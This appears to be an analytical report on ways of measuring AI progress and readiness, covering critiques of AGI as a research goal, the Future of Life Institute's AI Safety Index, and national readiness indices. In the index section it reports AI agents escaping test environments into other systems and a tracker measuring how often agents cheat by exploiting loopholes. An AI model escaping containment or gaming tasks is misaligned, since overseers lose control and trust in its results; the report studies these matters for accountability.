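In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) argue that comparing AI with people is the wrong way to measure progress. They accuse the leading AI companies of three linked commitments: competing with humans, making machines autonomous, and concentrating decisions in a few hands. Their extreme example is Microsoft, which employed three of the paper's seven writers and invested $1 billion through OpenAI when OpenAI had about 150 employees.

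Part of the objection to making human level the goal is economic. Employers keep people when a machine is much worse at a task, and once it is much better, further improvements are useful and displace few workers. Near human level, a small improvement can displace many workers for little benefit. Suppose a worker does a task for $30, and a machine can now do it for $29. If the worker's next best job pays $20, the employer saves $1 and the worker loses $10. A benchmark that makes human level the goal directs research towards the range where this is most likely to happen.

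Siddarth and colleagues prefer projects like DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Computers were already better at this than people, and the results help medical researchers instead of replacing them. AlphaFold's developers still measured its progress, by comparing its predictions with shapes that laboratories had worked out. The objection to human parity as a target is therefore compatible with many capability measures. For example, a benchmark could measure how much better a nurse or an engineer works with an AI system than without it.

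They also argue that intelligence belongs largely to groups and cultures. Anatomically modern humans made very slow progress with stone tools until they had institutions for sharing and remembering what they learned. If this is right, a society that improves its schools or its public debate becomes more intelligent, although no test of an individual person or machine would detect the change.

Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, still holds this view. Fortune (2026) reports that he was pleased that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson was increasingly calling for AI that complements people, which Acemoglu had urged for almost two decades.

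### AGI as a research goal

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) turn these concerns into advice for the field. They describe six traps that they think talk of AGI makes worse:

| Trap | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | People use one word for different goals and assume they agree |
| Supercharging bad science | Researchers make vague claims that are hard to test or refute |
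| Presuming value-neutrality | Researchers treat political or ethical choices as technical ones |
| Goal lottery | Money, fashion or luck decides which goals researchers pursue |
| Generality debt | Developers rely on a tool's flexibility and put off deciding what it is for |
| Normalised exclusion | Affected communities and experts in other fields have no say |

They criticise a 2022 paper by Fei and colleagues as an example of bad science, for treating a model's ability to link objects with their visual context as evidence of "imagination". They cite the pursuit of top benchmark scores as an example of a goal lottery, which is why they are doubtful about ARC-AGI.

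They recommend that researchers choose specific goals, pursue many of them at once, and involve more people in the choice. They also consider keeping AGI as the goal and defining it better. They accept that Morris and colleagues avoided some of the traps by separating the disagreements about AGI. But people often want AGI as a goal because it would unite the field, which conflicts with having many specific goals. There is also so much hype around the term that careful researchers cannot control how others use it.

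The traps are real, but most of them also occur in research unrelated to AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give examples but don't compare AGI research with other research, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage the term itself causes. Their advice also has a drawback, because the pursuit of general ability has produced results. OpenAI has aimed at AGI for years, and one of its models proved the Navier–Stokes result. A field of only small, specific projects might not have built that model.

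If the field must have one overarching goal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would make it "the support and benefit of human beings". That goal is at least as vague as AGI, and OpenAI's mission already says that AGI should benefit all of humanity. People could easily agree on this wording while disagreeing about what it requires, which is the first trap in the table.

### Whether maturity changes the subject

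Societal maturity can't serve as a measure of AGI. Someone who wants to know whether a machine is intelligent will learn nothing from a report on the courts or the civil service. A society could be ready for an AGI that never arrives, or unable to cope with AI that is still mediocre.

Many people ask about AGI because they want to know what will happen to their jobs, their safety or their country. Suppose two countries get the same model. In one, regulators can inspect how companies use it and the courts can stop abuses. In the other, only the president's security service has access. Any test of the model gives the same score in both countries, so the score can't explain why life gets better in one and worse in the other. Judging society's maturity instead changes the subject, but it may be more useful to these people.

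### How vague maturity is

"Maturity" seems even vaguer than "AGI". Amodei ends by saying that humanity's survival will depend on "our spirit and our soul", which no one could measure. Other parts of the idea are easier to assess. Bostrom's list suggests asking whether states could detect a small group building a weapon, and whether rival powers could enforce an agreement between them. Amodei's essay suggests asking how few people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation, and whether governments have up-to-date figures on which industries use AI. He says governments currently lack such figures.

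It is harder to agree on what a mature society would look like. Bostrom thinks that general protection against black balls would take constant surveillance of the whole world. Amodei considers mass surveillance of a country's own people completely illegitimate, so a world that met Bostrom's standard could fail his. The word "mature" also both describes and evaluates, as "intelligent" does, so the argument in *Unsocial Intelligence* applies to it too. Anyone who scores companies or countries on maturity has to choose what counts as mature.

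Judging society's maturity is no less political than judging progress towards AGI, but a finding about a particular institution usually suggests a remedy. If a parliament learns that its regulator has no right to inspect AI laboratories, it can grant that right. It is unclear what the parliament should do when it learns that a model has scored 57 percent on a measure of AGI.

### Whether powerful AI is inevitable

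Every child who lives long enough becomes a teenager, so comparing technology's development to adolescence implies that powerful AI will arrive and that we can only choose how to behave when it does. Amodei does think powerful AI was probably inevitable from the invention of the transistor, and he calls the idea of stopping it, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argues that if one company stopped, others would carry on, and if all the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would.

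The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that talk of AGI gives AI a "veneer of inevitability" and gives governments an excuse to do nothing. It points to the US government's Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, which spent a billion dollars pursuing general advances in AI and failed. Siddarth and colleagues also reject the idea that society is locked into its present path. They note that personal computers and the internet came from people who wanted to extend human abilities rather than replace people.

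Amodei's own proposals imply that at least the pace of AI development is open to choice. He wants democracies to deny China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and expects this to give democracies a few years to develop AI more carefully. Yet he also says that nobody could enforce an agreement to stop. These claims are in tension, because countries that control the chip supply could use it to enforce limits on everyone, including their own companies. This would work only until other countries could make enough good chips themselves, so he may still be right about the long run.

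The case for judging society's maturity doesn't depend on very capable AI being inevitable. Its first premise could be that such AI is coming unless people prevent it. An assessment of maturity would then include society's ability to prevent or delay it.

### Who makes the argument

Anthropic sells the technology that Amodei warns about, and by his account its valuation had grown more than sixfold in a year. He describes the huge sums AI can earn as a trap that makes restraint very difficult. The business news site Quartz agreed, but added that he was "standing in it, collecting revenue". Frazier is broadly sympathetic but also recommends some scepticism because of Amodei's financial stake. AI Now goes further and argues that warnings of catastrophe help the industry by making its flawed products seem all-powerful.

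A speaker's interests don't make an argument false, and Sagan, Bostrom and Ord made this argument before Anthropic existed. Parts of Amodei's essay also run against his interests. He ranks AI companies as a danger just behind authoritarian states and democracies with advanced AI, and thinks ordinary corporate governance is unlikely to be good enough for them.

His interests matter more when he proposes remedies. Chip controls would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors as well as the Chinese state. The state laws he praises exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, which should spare smaller rivals, though Frazier notes that startups dispute this. His interests also matter when he makes claims that outsiders can't easily check, such as that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's own research substantially. Readers can agree with him that society is unprepared and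 still want someone outside Anthropic to check how fast its models are improving and whether the company keeps its promises.

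## Grading the companies that build AI

In 1986 the US Defense Department, which kept receiving software that was late and full of faults, wanted a way to assess contractors before it hired them. It asked the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre it funds at Carnegie Mellon University. Watts Humphrey, who had come from IBM, led the early work, and in 1991 the institute published the Capability Maturity Model. The model judges an organisation by how it works rather than by any one product, and it has five levels:

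1. Initial: there are few fixed procedures, and success depends on talented people working very hard.
2. Repeatable: managers track costs, schedules and requirements well enough to repeat a success on a similar project.
3. Defined: the whole organisation follows a documented standard process.
4. Managed: staff measure the process and the quality of the product, and use the figures to control both.
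5. Optimizing: the organisation uses these measurements to keep improving.

To reach a level, a contractor has to meet every requirement for that level and every level below it, so excellent testing can't make up for chaotic planning.

### Did mature contractors write better software?

On the whole, organisations with more mature processes did make better software. In 1994 James Herbsleb and colleagues at the institute collected results from 13 organisations that were using the model. Among those that supplied figures, productivity rose by a median of 35 percent a year, and defects reported after release fell by a median of 39 percent a year. But the organisations had volunteered their data, and one whose efforts had failed would have had little reason to take part. Donald Harter, Mayuram Krishnan and Sandra Slaughter published better evidence in 2000, from 30 products that one company had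 made over 12 years. Products made with more mature processes had fewer defects. These processes took extra work, but the company saved more work than that because it had fewer defects to fix.

James Bach, a software tester, objected in 1994 that Microsoft, Apple and other successful firms would probably have been at level 1. A rating also applied to a whole organisation but was often based on a few projects, so the team that won a contract might work quite differently. Once the Defense Department began to expect level 3 for its largest programmes, contractors had a reason to pursue the rating for its own sake.

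Still, researchers could check the model against outcomes, because software defects are common enough to count. Anyone who grades AI companies on their ability to prevent a catastrophe has no similar record of outcomes to check the grades against.

### Yudkowsky's six dimensions

Eliezer Yudkowsky drew up a list of what an organisation would need in order to build AGI safely. He wrote it in 2017, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, released it five years later, after its staff had repeatedly failed to produce a rewrite they liked. Yudkowsky (2022), in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, rates a project on these points:

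- Trustworthy command: the people with legal and practical control understand the dangers and can be trusted with the result.
- Research closure: the project can keep its discoveries to itself.
- Strong operational security: outsiders can't steal its work.
- Commitment to the common good: the project isn't seeking power or wealth for its own members.
- Alignment mindset: its people take seriously how hard it is to make an AI pursue the intended goals.
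- Requisite resources: it has enough money, computing power and talent to compete.

Each dimension has several grades, starting with "token" effort. On security, a token effort means strangers can't wander through the building. In an adequate project, even a major government would need an unusual effort to steal the work unnoticed. Its staff have passed the kind of screening governments use for security clearances, and the AI runs in a guarded room on computers with no outside connection.

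On alignment mindset, the leaders of a token project vaguely understand that an AI won't automatically do what the boss wants, and they have hired some people who at least appear to be working on the problem. An adequate project treats alignment as most of the job of building AGI. Its technical lead has produced important new ideas about alignment and can overrule almost anyone. The team has also written down the assumptions on which safety depends and keeps checking that they are true.

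MIRI said in 2017 that it knew of no project that met all its conditions. The dimensions are minimum requirements, like the levels of the Capability Maturity Model, but they rest on argument alone. Outsiders would also find them hard to apply. Judging whether someone's ideas about alignment are important takes an expert, and experts disagree. A project with good research closure would publish little for anyone to grade.

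### The AI Safety Index

The most detailed public grades come from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The latest edition of Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) appeared in July and covers nine companies. It uses 37 indicators in six domains:

- Risk assessment (6 indicators): tests for dangerous abilities, including tests by outsiders.
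- Current harms (9): scores on safety benchmarks, privacy, serious incidents and military use.
- Safety frameworks (4): the company's published rules for managing severe risks.
- Existential safety (4): plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds people.
- Governance and accountability (4): legal structure and the treatment of whistleblowers.
- Information sharing (10): openness about models and incidents, and the company's position on regulation.

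The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June from company documents, research papers, benchmarks and news reports, and sent each company a 35-question survey. A panel of seven then graded the companies. Its members include Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, and Sneha Revanur, who founded a youth group that campaigns for AI regulation. The panelists graded only the domains they knew about and decided for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

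| Company | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
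| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The companies' worst grades are for existential safety. Reviewers found no explicit safety strategy even at the top three companies, which did better than the rest mainly because they publish research and support outside researchers. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". Another criticised the reliance on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because "detection is not prevention".

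Some of these low grades reflect the state of the science as well as the companies' conduct. If nobody knows how to control an AI much more capable than people, no company can earn an A. But a company can still choose not to build such a system, so a D+ for going ahead without a plan may be too high.

Averaging also hides weak grades. Anthropic's B+ for information sharing counts as much as its D+ for existential safety, although openness is little use if the company loses control of its AI. Under the Capability Maturity Model's rule, a company cannot rank above its weakest domain, so Anthropic would have got a D+ overall.

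### Small differences between grades

The letter grades make the companies look further apart than their scores do. The institute seems to round down, so a B- needs 2.7, a C+ needs 2.3 and a D- needs 0.7. Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04 points, OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 (although one passage of the report gives it a C+), and xAI failed by 0.05.

If a domain had three reviewers and one of them had given a company a B instead of a C, the domain score would have risen by a third of a point and the overall score by a sixth of that, or about 0.056. That would have been enough to move any of the three companies up a grade. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed. One reviewer's grade could easily make the difference between OpenAI's C and a C+, though the gap between Anthropic and Mistral is far too large to depend on one reviewer.

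### Four editions

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D | F | D | D- |
| xAI | D- | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | | F | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | | | D- | D- |
| Mistral | | | | F |

Anthropic has led every edition, and the top three all have better grades than in 2024, but only Meta has improved its letter grade since December 2025. Kulp (2025) reports in *It's 'kind of jarring'* that the existential-safety grades were already all Ds and Fs in the December 2025 edition.

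The editions aren't strictly comparable, because the latest one added a reviewer and two indicators, for serious incidents and military use. The grading standard is meant to be absolute, but a reviewer may reasonably expect more precautions from a company whose models have become more dangerous, so an unchanged grade could hide some improvement. However, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development.

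### Do the grades predict anything?

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies with the best grades, both disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and got into other computer systems. If such incidents had happened at two of the nine companies at random, the chance of it being these two would have been 1 in 36, so someone might conclude that a high grade is a bad sign.

The nine companies did not run equal risks, so the two incidents don't show that Anthropic and OpenAI have worse safety practices than the rest. Both companies have some of the most capable agents and test them heavily, which gives the agents more opportunities to escape. They also have two of the best grades for information sharing, and a similar incident at a more secretive company might never have become public. Two cases are too few to tell whether these factors or bad safety practices explain why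 the known incidents happened at these companies. A fair comparison would need the number of incidents per hour of agent use at all nine companies, under the same reporting rules. The incidents do show that a company can lead the index and still fail to contain its agents.

The panel's written comments may be more useful here than its grades. The panel warned that companies gave too little attention to the risks of using new models internally, and noted that OpenAI had completed some external testing only after broad internal use. A board or regulator could act on that finding even if it was unsure whether OpenAI deserved a C or a C+.

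Tests of the models' behaviour offer another rough check. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results from Gray Swan, a security startup that measured how often AI agents exploit loopholes instead of doing the task. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 percent of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1 percent of the time. A model from xAI, which the panel gave a failing grade, cheated 50.9 percent of the time, and models from Z.ai were among the worst. So far these results fit the index fairly well.

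Google does not fit this pattern. Its Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8 percent of the time, more than xAI's Grok 4.7, yet two other Gemini models were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. A single grade for Google DeepMind can't show these differences between models, just as a contractor's maturity level could not describe each of its teams. Cheating on a test is also very different from the disasters that the existential-safety grades are about.

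### Published documents and missing replies

The Future of Life Institute mostly has to rely on what companies choose to publish, whereas assessors using the Capability Maturity Model could visit a contractor, interview its staff and read its project files. The institute says it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. Companies also rarely disclose how well they protect their models from theft, so the institute can't assess this, and the index largely lacks one of Yudkowsky's six dimensions.

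Only five of the nine companies answered the survey, and they took the top five places. The institute admits that it struggles to tell a company with poor practices from one that says little about them. A company that doesn't answer leaves the panel with less evidence, and it also loses credit because answering the survey is itself one of the indicators. Meta, which had not answered the previous survey, answered this one and rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI stopped answering and fell from fourth to seventh. Survey responses can't fully explain these changes, because reviewers also marked xAI down over reports that its chatbot Grok had produced sexual images of minors.

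Mistral came last and had ignored repeated requests to take part. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* says the company objected that the framework doesn't suit its way of developing AI. Mistral releases open models, which anyone can download and modify. Its objection is fair for some indicators, since a developer can't easily stop people from removing a model's safeguards on their own computers. But a developer that can't recall a model has more reason to test it before release, and a company that releases open models can still protect whistleblowers.

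Chinese companies tend to follow state rules and draft standards rather than publish voluntary commitments, so the institute gave the panel a summary of Chinese regulation to help it judge the companies fairly. The panel still criticised Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek for leaving existential safety entirely to the government.

### The institute's own campaigns

The Future of Life Institute also campaigns on AI. Its home page carries the slogan "Fighting for a human future" and promotes several public declarations about AI. In October 2025 the institute organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. One of the ten indicators for information sharing is whether a company has endorsed that statement.

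If reviewers weighted all the indicators in that domain equally, the endorsement would count for a sixtieth of the overall grade. That is at most about 0.07 points, but still more than Anthropic needed for a B-. The endorsement also has nothing to do with sharing information, since a company that disclosed everything but sincerely thought the ban a mistake would still lose marks. If the institute dropped this indicator, the index would be more credible and the ranking would barely change.

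### Verdicts from people who left

Miles Brundage, who later made the bet with Gary Marcus, was OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for AGI until he resigned in October 2024. In his farewell post he wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world wasn't ready either. He did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. He said that whether they were on track to be ready in time was a separate question, and that it depended on safety culture, regulation and how hard the technical problems turned out to be.

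Brundage had worked at OpenAI, so he knew things that no outside panel could learn from documents. But he knew the other laboratories less well, and he did not provide a test for when a laboratory is ready. His verdict has mattered more since Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era in September 2026. If Brockman was right, the laboratories had less than two years to prepare after Brundage's warning. In the summer before the announcement, none had earned more than a D+ for existential safety.

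Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic that same month, was harsher. Fortune (2026) quotes his view that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not really grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful. This is one person's impression, but it concerns safety culture, which the Future of Life Institute says its method may undervalue. If he is right, Anthropic could do well on paperwork and still take enormous risks.

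### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build such AI first, of quietly weakening its safety pledges, and of lobbying for self-serving regulation. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Dan Hendrycks, who runs the centre, also led the work on the ten-domain definition of AGI. Constantin (2026) points out in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the signatories, who include both safety researchers and people who want to build AI as fast as possible, rarely agree about AI. The centre's *AISN #86* reported more than 1,000 signatories within a week.

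Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, signed the statement, and so did two of its other senior staff and David Krueger, a member of the index's panel. Their institute had ranked Anthropic first four times in a row. The two positions are consistent, because a company graded C+ can be the best of nine and still be unsafe. The ranking is useful to an investor choosing between AI companies, but a government deciding whether any of them should continue needs an absolute judgement of their safety. Krueger's signature makes it harder, though, to regard the panel as neutral about Anthropic in future editions.

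The charge about pledges is well founded. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that in February Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally if it lacked adequate safeguards, and the index's panel criticised the change. Anthropic's own filing for investors supports the charge about racing, describing a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next.

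The lobbying charge is more doubtful. The Center for AI Safety says Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York, whereas the index's panel described the company's engagement with policy as generally positive. Both descriptions can fit the same conduct. In 2024 Anthropic asked for changes to a California safety bill, SB 1047, and then said the amended version's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Critics can describe those requests as an attempt to weaken the bill, and Anthropic can say they were meant to make it workable. Deciding between them would require examining each amendment, and neither the statement nor a letter grade includes that analysis.

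Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment for *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). The next day, at the opening of trading, Dario Amodei promised that the company would pace the training and deployment of its AI, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that it was safe. He compared Anthropic to a driver who could go at 200 miles an hour and chooses 90. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) does not present his promise as a reply to the petitioners' statement, though it addresses the same worry. Critics complain that Anthropic has already dropped one promise of this kind, so another promise can't answer their complaint. Outsiders would need to know what evidence Anthropic requires before it speeds up again, and who besides Anthropic is allowed to check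 that evidence.

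## Rating countries and public institutions on readiness for AI

Outsiders usually need a government to give them the right to inspect an AI company. Several organisations publish indices that rate governments on their readiness for AI. A high rank mostly means that a country is well placed to adopt AI, not that it has AI under control.

### The Oxford Insights index

One of the best-known indices, from Oxford Insights, dates from 2017. According to the *Government AI Readiness Index 2019* (2019), its purpose was to show how well placed governments were to take advantage of AI in their operations and public services. The latest edition, by Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026), assesses more broadly how far a government can use AI to benefit the public. It covers 195 countries and uses 69 indicators, grouped into six pillars.

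| Pillar | Weight | What it covers | US | Denmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure | 25% | Computing power, networks and data | 91.77 | 59.51 |
| Development and diffusion | 25% | The AI industry, skills and the spread of AI | 88.16 | 58.91 |
| Governance | 15% | Principles and rules that protect people | 82.50 | 94.02 |
| Public sector adoption | 15% | Government's own use of AI, and online services | 92.87 | 85.26 |
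| Policy capacity | 10% | Strategy, resources and international cooperation | 92.50 | 92.50 |
| Resilience | 10% | Coping with disruption and new security risks | 78.28 | 90.01 |
| **Total** | | | **88.4** | **74.7** |

The weights are inferred, but they reproduce to two decimal places the overall scores for India, Türkiye and Kazakhstan in The Astana Times' *South and Central Asia Steps Up AI Readiness* (2026). With these weights, the United States ranks first with 88.4, followed by France with 80.8 and the United Kingdom with 77.7. China ranks eighth, although Iida and colleagues think a complete picture would put it higher.

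Infrastructure and industry make up half of the index's total score. Governance and resilience make up a quarter, and they come closest to measuring a country's capacity to restrain AI or withstand its harms. But the governance pillar measures restraint only loosely. Saudi Arabia scores 93.21 on it, slightly more than the UK's 92.27. Saudi Arabia may well have good written principles, but it is an absolute monarchy, and its courts are much less able than British ones to stop the government from misusing AI.

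Adoption is also hard to measure. Iida and colleagues give France the third-highest score in the world for public sector adoption, 97.18. Yet France came last of ten countries in Public First's survey index, as reported in The News International's *Which countries are worst and best in public sector AI race?*, and nearly 45 percent of its public servants said they never used AI at work. Public First's *Methodology* gives a sample of about 300 people per country, so chance might shift that figure by about six points, far too little to explain the contrast. Iida and colleagues give credit for digital policy and online services, whereas Public First asked workers what they did. Zawya's *Saudi Arabia ranks first globally in public sector AI adoption* names Google, which has an interest in adoption, as the survey's sponsor.

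### The IMF index

The IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* covers 174 economies as of 2023. It is a simple average of four scores:

- Digital infrastructure, including internet access, online government services and the reliability of the post.
- Human capital and labour market policies, including schooling, science graduates and social protection.
- Innovation and economic integration, including research spending and tariffs.
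- Regulation and ethics, which covers how well the law adapts to digital business, how effective the government is, and whether citizens can hold it to account.

The formula (*x* − *x*<sub>min</sub>) / (*x*<sub>max</sub> − *x*<sub>min</sub>) converts each indicator to a number from 0 to 1, where the minimum and maximum come from the whole set of countries. If research spending ranges from 0 to 5 percent of GDP, a country that spends 2 percent scores 0.4. If the highest spender then raises its spending to 6 percent, that country's score drops to 0.33, even though it still spends 2 percent.

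The International Monetary Fund (IMF) says its AI index focuses on countries' preparedness to adopt AI, not their leadership in inventing it. NDTV's *International Monetary Fund maps 174 countries artificial intelligence readiness* ranks Singapore first with 0.80, followed by Denmark with 0.78 and the US with 0.77. China is 31st with 0.63. The IMF advises against using the index for rankings because several indicators rely on people's perceptions.

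The IMF index gives some indication of how well a country could withstand harm from AI, because it covers social protection, which would help people who lost their jobs to AI. But nothing under "regulation and ethics" is specific to AI. A country could get full marks even if none of its officials had the right to inspect an AI system or the skill to understand it. *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes* (Puerta Pereira, 2025) likewise classifies both the IMF index and the 2024 Oxford Insights index under "AI development & adoption", separately from indexes on governance and responsibility.

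### How the weights choose the winner

In an invented example, the country of Arlen has fast networks, a large AI industry and hardly any inspectors, so it scores 90 for adoption and 40 for oversight. A second country, Brevia, uses less AI but checks it carefully, so it scores 60 for adoption and 80 for oversight.

| Weight on oversight | Arlen | Brevia |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 77.5 | 65 |
| 50% | 65 | 70 |
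| 75% | 52.5 | 75 |

They swap places when oversight counts for three-sevenths of the total, or about 43 percent. No fact about either country has changed.

Something similar happens with real scores. On a plain average of governance and resilience, Denmark comes first and the US fourteenth. But the US leads by so much on the other pillars that Denmark would overtake it overall only if governance and resilience made up about 65 percent of the total. Someone who cares equally about adoption and oversight would still put the US ahead, at least on these indicators.

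### When the model works and the institution doesn't

A national score is also a poor guide to how ready a particular hospital or ministry is. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* reports that 32 of 36 countries train officials in AI, but only 13 offer training in using it for public services.

Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 patients for a disease that 2 percent of them have. Its AI model catches 90 percent of the cases and wrongly flags 5 percent of the healthy patients, which makes 180 correct alerts and 490 false ones. If the specialists have time for only 200 of the 670 flagged patients, and see them in no particular order, they will reach about 54 of the 200 who are sick. A model that caught 95 percent of cases would add only about two more, so the hospital would help more people by hiring specialists. In a ministry, the obstacle might be legal, because a model that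 detects benefit fraud is useless if the ministry has no authority to combine the records the model requires.

*Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) describes two projects in a large public school system that ran into such obstacles. One estimated children's body measurements from photographs to find those who might need help. The team collected data and built an early model within two months, but getting approval and access at more schools took over six more months. Wider use still depended on more representative data, staff to whom schools could refer children, and legal permission to share health-related records.

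The other project analysed recordings of children reading aloud to find early signs of learning difficulties. Reviewers wanted several things in place before it could expand: limits on who could see a child's risk score, safeguards against stigmatising labels, consent procedures, and a plan for continuing the work if the leadership changed.

From these cases Legara and colleagues developed a screen called Institutional Alignment Readiness. A team that wants to introduce a particular system checks five conditions:

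1. Institutional and operational fit: somebody has authority to approve the system, staff can learn to use it, and it suits their working routine.
2. Data: the institution can lawfully and practically obtain data that represent the people concerned.
3. Human oversight: qualified people can review results, overrule the system and refer cases onwards.
4. Money: there is a budget for maintenance and retraining after the pilot ends.
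5. Regulation: the institution has settled privacy, consent and the right to challenge a result.

The team should include technical staff, compliance experts, frontline workers and an outside reviewer. It decides whether the institution is not ready, or is ready for internal validation, a limited pilot or broader use, and it doesn't add up a score to do so. An unlawful data transfer would stop the project, while a shortage of trained staff might only restrict it to a pilot. In the hospital above, the team would find the shortage of specialists when it checked the third condition, before anyone switched the model on.

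This avoids the trouble with Arlen, because a large budget can't make up for missing legal authority. But the evidence for the screen is thin. Legara and colleagues derived the five conditions from the same two projects that illustrate them, and they say independent teams need to try it in other sectors and countries. Because the screen assesses a single system, it also can't show whether a country is ready for AI in general.

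### Absorption capacity

An institution that passes such a screen in January can be out of date by June. In *Beyond the AGI Spectacle*, Amarda Shehu, the chief AI officer of George Mason University in Virginia, therefore treats readiness as a speed. Shehu defines "absorption capacity" as the rate at which people and institutions can integrate new AI capabilities and adapt their practices and rules while keeping meaningful oversight. AI products change within weeks, but a university takes years to develop a new curriculum and has to put new policies through committees.

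Suppose a university can properly review 12 AI products a year, but its staff start using 30 new ones each year. After three years, they will be using 54 unreviewed products. Doubling the number of reviews would cut that backlog to 18, but it would still be growing. An index that gave the university credit for having a review committee would not show the backlog. The World Bank's *How are governments using AI?*, based on a survey of 60 economies, reports a similar pattern in government, where officials' access to AI is outpacing formal guidance.

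Shehu also describes how oversight can disappear without anyone deciding to give it up. A scheduling assistant, for example, first suggests meeting times and later confirms them. After accepting hundreds of recommendations, people may no longer be able to reconstruct why something happened. A student who appeals against a decision may get only the system's average accuracy as an explanation.

Shehu offers no way to measure absorption capacity and admits having no good answer to how governance could adapt fast enough. But parts of absorption capacity seem measurable. An auditor could count the AI systems in use, record how long reviews take, and check whether staff can explain a random sample of past decisions. An auditor would find it harder to detect what Shehu calls institutional misalignment, in which systems that each serve their owner well produce a bad result together. A hospital's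 system might cut costs while an insurer's cuts payouts, and both institutions could look ready when assessed separately.

### Readiness for AI that can suffer

All the measures so far treat AI as a tool. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026) measures how prepared 30 countries and the European Union are for the possibility that an AI system could feel pleasure or suffering. Rost takes no position on whether that will happen.

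The index has six categories. Policy and the readiness of professions such as law and medicine count for 20 percent each. Institutional engagement, research, public discourse and adaptive capacity count for 15 percent each. Language models scored each place against a rubric, then reviewers checked and revised the scores over several rounds.

The UK scored highest, with 49 out of 100, ahead of the EU with 46.75 and the US with 45.25. Turkey scored lowest, with 14.25. None of those rated reached 60, the threshold for "moderately prepared". The average score was 50 for research and 17 for professional readiness, so scientists who study consciousness are far ahead of the doctors, lawyers and journalists who might have to act on their findings.

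The new question changes the order considerably. The table compares positions among the 30 countries that appear in both indices.

| Country | Oxford Insights | Sentience Readiness Index |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1st | 2nd |
| United Kingdom | 3rd | 1st |
| Netherlands | 4th | 18th |
| China | 7th | 20th |
| Japan | 13th | 3rd |
| Mexico | 30th | 14th |

Some of these changes make sense. The UK has a law on animal sentience and a standing committee that examines how government policy affects sentient animals. These give it a model for dealing with other minds, which an index of broadband and data centres would not count.

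Other changes are less convincing. Mexico has the highest policy score, 62, mainly because its legislators have proposed many AI bills, but a bill about AI in general shows little about readiness for sentient AI. The Dutch result is also unreliable, because repeated scoring gave the Netherlands between 30.4 and 50.3 points, and the top of that range would have put it ahead of the UK. Rost accepts that small differences between countries may be noise. The low scores across all countries are better evidence, since even the leaders' highest scores left them far from prepared.

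### Rankings that change what they rank

People who are ranked tend to respond to the ranking. In 2007 the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder described how American law schools reacted to a magazine's ranking. Some moved applicants with weaker test scores into part-time courses, where the scores didn't count towards the ranking. Some gave their graduates temporary jobs to improve their employment figures.

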